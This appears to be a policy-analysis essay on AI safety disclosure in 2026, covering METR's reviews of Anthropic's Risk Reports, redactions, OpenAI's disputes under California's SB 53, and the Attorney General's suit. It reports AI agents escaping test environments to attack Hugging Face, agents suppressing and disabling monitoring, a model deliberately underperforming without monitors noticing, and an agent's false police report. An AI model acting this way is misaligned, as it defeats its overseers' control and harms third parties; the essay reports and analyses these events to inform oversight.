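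METR had already reviewed part of the first Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model wasn't capable of automating research.

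*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

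Private examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

In November, METR examined the speed of AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

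This disagreement was over a few words. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

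Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate. But its policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers most needed to know how close the company thought it was to that threshold. Anthropic told them it was below the threshold but didn't say it was very close.

### What Anthropic redacted

On the same day, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending on October 29, and they held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They also learned when most employees had first been able to use each model, which outsiders can't tell from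 launch dates. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A composite of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

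Readers can dispute those numbers because METR was free to publish them. They are less able to judge METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, because some of the evidence about other explanations is secret.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

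Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. METR removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of these redactions had affected the group's conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) received a version containing five passages that the public one omits.

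Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions for the same reason Anthropic gave.

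This is a better argument than ordinary trade secrecy. A company that publishes what sped up its research helps its competitors and, if faster AI research is dangerous, also increases the danger. But the argument applies far more to methods than to results. A rival couldn't speed up its research by learning that Anthropic thought its own speed-up might exceed a factor of two. That statement became public in November without any obvious harm, and Anthropic could probably have published it in August.

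Withholding evidence also harms safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially awkward. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and tell good evaluators from ones too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR itself didn't publish its prompts or code when it investigated the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

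Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. If so, an auditor going through a card sentence by sentence would find little to check, and would do better to look for new evidence.

### Can a private reviewer stand in for the reader?

METR's reviews gave the public information that Anthropic's reports had not, including the miscounted survey answer, the doubts about monitoring and the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two". But readers still couldn't weigh the evidence themselves. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The METR team disagreed about the speed of Anthropic's progress, and outsiders can't fully assess whether the majority or the dissenters had the better case.

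Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve that much trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models. METR's website also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens (credits for running their models).

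Gyges wrote in September, before the autumn reviews. Those reviews count against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, because METR publicly contradicted the company on the number that mattered most for its threshold. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can't make Anthropic act on a published disagreement.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It could have blocked the October review, which was that review's weakest feature. But in November Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, so readers may get franker conclusions without much more of the evidence.

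METR's arrangements with other companies have a similar limit. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report assessing all four, but the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

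A reviewer who had every document would still miss some problems. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The security blog's commentary describes the result as a quiet, retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's documents would probably have missed the gap too, because finding it required testing the classifiers.

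Mowshowitz would like Congress to read the unredacted METR assessment, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A committee with a subpoena wouldn't depend on Anthropic's permission, but it would need technical advice to understand training data, and much of the relevant expertise is at METR and the AI companies.

Outside review also takes time. Jurkovic and colleagues published their findings 67 days after Anthropic's August report, and METR published its review of automated research 83 days after the report. By then, customers had been using Claude Fable 5.1, released in early September, for about two months.

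## Have disclosure rules changed any release decisions?

A developer that knows it must publish a system card might test earlier, add a safeguard or hold the model back. The clearest proof that a rule had this effect would be a company admitting that it postponed a launch because the card wasn't ready or because of what the card would reveal. No company has publicly admitted this since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

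That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public record contains more of the rules' failures than of their successes. A company that fixes a problem before launch to avoid having to describe it has no reason to tell anyone, while watchdogs look for broken promises and publicise the ones they find.

Outsiders who can read a safety document sometimes still can't tell whether it affected a release decision. Google DeepMind produced a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. An outside review could not determine whether this safety case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5. It may have affected the decision if Google's leadership read it before approving the release, but not if it was written afterwards.

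### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards on models at that level to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

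Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own card. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards for the High level. On page 29, as Gallagher recounts, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI later called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the card had clarified what it meant.

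Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

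OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a policy, because a model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after ten minutes is less likely to escape control than one that can work for days. But if OpenAI meant to require both abilities, it could have revised the framework before it had a model to release. It also gave itself the benefit of the doubt on a quality it couldn't measure well. By contrast, in its later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated some models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had reached it.

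SB 53's good-faith exemption could protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it doesn't clearly excuse a failure to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and none has done so. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to choose a safety plan, be honest about it, and change it openly if necessary. The card helped expose the problem, since critics would have had much less to compare with the framework if OpenAI had left out page 29. But they could make that comparison only after the release, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

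### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets tiers from one to three for all of them except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

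The Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulations.

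Readers could get most of the missing information on two of the four risks from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ratings, because the definitions are so similar.

| Risk | What the tier describes | Closest Preparedness rating | Could a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tier 3: finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help | Critical | Yes, a Critical rating implies Tier 3 |
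| Chemical and biological weapons | Tier 2: gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards creating a known threat | High | Mostly, since a High rating implies at least Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | None | No |
| Loss of control | Tier 2: matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by several methods | None, apart from some overlap with AI self-improvement | No |

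OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so adding "Tier 3" to the card would have given readers almost no new information. A loss-of-control tier would have been more informative. OpenAI had disclosed that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. A model reaches Tier 2 partly by being able to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Readers needed OpenAI's judgement on whether Astra could do that reliably and against enough different methods, which the tier would have supplied.

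The framework's wording gives OpenAI some good defences. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The section on safeguards doesn't list any by tier, although Fortune reported that OpenAI had committed to different safeguards for each tier. In that section, OpenAI says it will tailor its safeguards to the model and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Assigning Astra to Tier 2 or 3 therefore wouldn't automatically have delayed its release.

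Still, OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it had a result, and SB 53 requires a summary of the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. If it didn't, it may not have followed its framework. OpenAI might answer that it assessed loss of control using other evidence, such as how often Astra misbehaved in simulated coding work, and summarised that evidence. A court could accept this, but readers would still not know how the evidence related to the tiers.

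OpenAI's description of its reports makes the dispute harder to settle. In the framework's section on model reporting, OpenAI says it documents its results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and will "also publish details" in system cards or other reporting at launch. OpenAI therefore treats the transparency report and the system card as separate documents, and promises to publish only details from the transparency report.

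That works in Europe, where the Model Report is confidential. In California, where the report must be public, OpenAI could comply by publishing either a separate report or a complete system card. It is unclear whether OpenAI published a separate report for any of the three models. In its defense to Fortune, the company cited its system cards and safety frameworks. If a separate report exists, it might contain the tiers, in which case the Midas Project would have checked the wrong document. If OpenAI was relying on the cards, any required summary they lacked would be missing altogether.

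Nothing suggests that the argument affected a release. The GPT-5.6 preview had been out since June, and Astra was already on sale when Fortune published the complaint on September 14. OpenAI could presumably have added a paragraph on loss of control without delaying a release.

### What the Attorney General sued over

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so Rob Bonta's choices show how much force the law has. So far he has publicly pursued a hack, but nothing involving a system card. In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models internally when their agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

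California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute on its first page, but not SB 53, which is newer than both. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair, and fraudulent business practices, so California could use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" also resembles SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published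 frameworks. But the state based the suit on laws that would have applied even if SB 53 had never passed.

According to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI was testing the models and hadn't released them, so it didn't have to publish a transparency report on them, but it disclosed the hack anyway.

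The lawsuit could change OpenAI's behaviour more than a fine would. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). If the court ordered OpenAI to contain its models in a particular way during testing, later releases could be delayed, since OpenAI would have to comply before it finished the tests.

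The case involves OpenAI's public statements about safety, though system cards aren't its focus. Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring people that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. If a court agrees that those assurances were deceptive, other developers will have a reason to check similar statements in their own system cards. Such a ruling would be a real consequence for a false report, but it would come long after the release.

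The investigation has also produced information that no system card had to contain. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

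Some of those publications may now count against OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI should have published less, but that carries a legal risk too, because Bonta also blames the company for a lack of transparency.

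OpenAI, which once opposed California's SB 53, has asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. As worded, the proposal might not cover agents that used another company's computers without touching confidential data. Monitoring would also do little for outsiders unless developers had to report what they found.

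### The pressure to find nothing

A disclosure rule works best when a worrying result has consequences, but those consequences also give a company a reason to avoid finding one. Holden Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic when he explained why the company had abandoned binding commitments. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026.

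Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. According to Gallagher, they argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, and that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient.

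One reasonable defence of the change is that staff can report a crossed threshold with less fear of the result if crossing it no longer forces a ruinous pause. Anthropic also added regular Risk Reports, so the public gained information as the policy became less binding. But a more honest finding is of limited use if the company can release the model regardless. The pressure to avoid reporting a crossed threshold also seems to have remained. In the August report, Anthropic told the public that its research speed-up was below a factor of two, while privately thinking it might be higher.

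SB 53 requires every large developer to keep its promises, which could have solved the problem of acting alone, but each developer writes its own promises and the law makes detailed ones riskier. Anthropic endorsed the bill, then met its requirements with a Frontier Compliance Framework that is thinner than its scaling policy, which it kept separate. OpenAI's use of two frameworks may have a similar effect. In February, critics treated its Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has designated a different document for California and described the Preparedness Framework as sometimes going beyond the law. However, if OpenAI cites its Preparedness tests as evidence that it followed the new framework, it will have more difficulty arguing that the older one has no legal weight.

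xAI offers a possible example of a limit that influenced a model. After releasing the coding model that broke its 50% limit on lying, it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. xAI may have trained the model until it passed, which is what a limit should encourage. A result so close to the line could also come from favourable testing choices, or from chance.

### What a $1 million penalty is worth

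Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and faces the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so:

$50 billion ÷ 525,600 ≈ $95,000 a minute

$1 million ÷ $95,000 ≈ 10.5 minutes

The company's weekly revenue is about $959 million, so it would earn back the penalty in about ten and a half minutes. If delaying a model by a week cost it 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose $9.6 million, more than nine times the penalty.

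| Event | Cost | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One violation at the maximum | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| Three releases, one violation each | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| Three releases, three missing tiers each | $9 million | 95 minutes |
| One week's delay that loses 1% of revenue | $9.6 million | 101 minutes |
| Six weeks' delay at the same rate | $58 million | 10 hours |

The 1% is an assumption. The true figure could be close to zero if customers kept paying for the old model while they waited, or much higher if they moved to a rival. A week's delay would cost more than the maximum penalty if it lost the company more than about 0.1% of the week's revenue. The company would also discount the penalty for the chance that it escaped one. If it expected California to act one time in five, the expected cost would be $200,000, or about two minutes of revenue.

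The same cap is a far greater burden for a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for the penalties. Such a company takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours.

Comparing the fine with a delay makes sense only if the company would have to delay the release to comply. A developer that hasn't finished its biology tests might have to wait for weeks. One that left finished results out of the card could add them in a few hours, and $1 million is a large penalty for avoiding that work. If it still leaves them out, it may fear what the results would reveal, or that a specific statement would bind it later.

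Even if a court counted three missing tiers in each of OpenAI's three disputed releases as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $9 million, slightly less than the cost of the week's delay. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would exceed that cost on the tenth day.

Lawsuits are the most important omission from the sum. An order to give up profits has no $1 million cap, and one equal to 0.1% of the hypothetical company's annual revenue would cost $50 million. Private groups can also sue under other laws. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask for a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. But neither this suit nor Bonta's depends on a late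 or incomplete card, so they deter careless testing more than poor disclosure.

Reputational damage is harder to estimate. Business customers may avoid a supplier that regulators accuse of deception, and researchers may not want to work there. But a disclosure dispute probably does less damage than news that a company's agents hacked somebody, because customers can easily understand a hack and few will follow an argument about whether "in conjunction with" was implied in a safety framework. After the February disclosure dispute, OpenAI released three more models without the tiers its new framework described.

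### The delays of autumn 2026

The best recent examples of developers changing their plans over safety are Anthropic's postponed training run and paused releases, and OpenAI's delay to its next flagship model. These delays would cost the companies far more than SB 53's penalty, so avoiding the fine can't be why they accepted them.

The July hack, which helped change Dario Amodei's mind about the pace of AI, is a more likely cause. According to Lecher, OpenAI responded in August by promising stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, more isolated test environments, less internet access and more monitoring of models' reasoning. The company didn't need a system card to learn that its containment had failed, because it had evidence from its own systems.

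Disclosure may still have contributed. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days of OpenAI making the hack public. Outsiders could then see that the problem went beyond one company. OpenAI might have found it hard to keep the incident secret, since Hugging Face already knew. But the disclosure that seems to have mattered most was a prompt account of an incident, which SB 53 didn't require in this case.

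Outside review may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to delay training. METR published its findings on the speed-up in Anthropic's research on November 5, and Amodei announced the delay on November 30. But Anthropic had its own data on the speed-up, which it had let METR see, and could have reached the same decision without the review.
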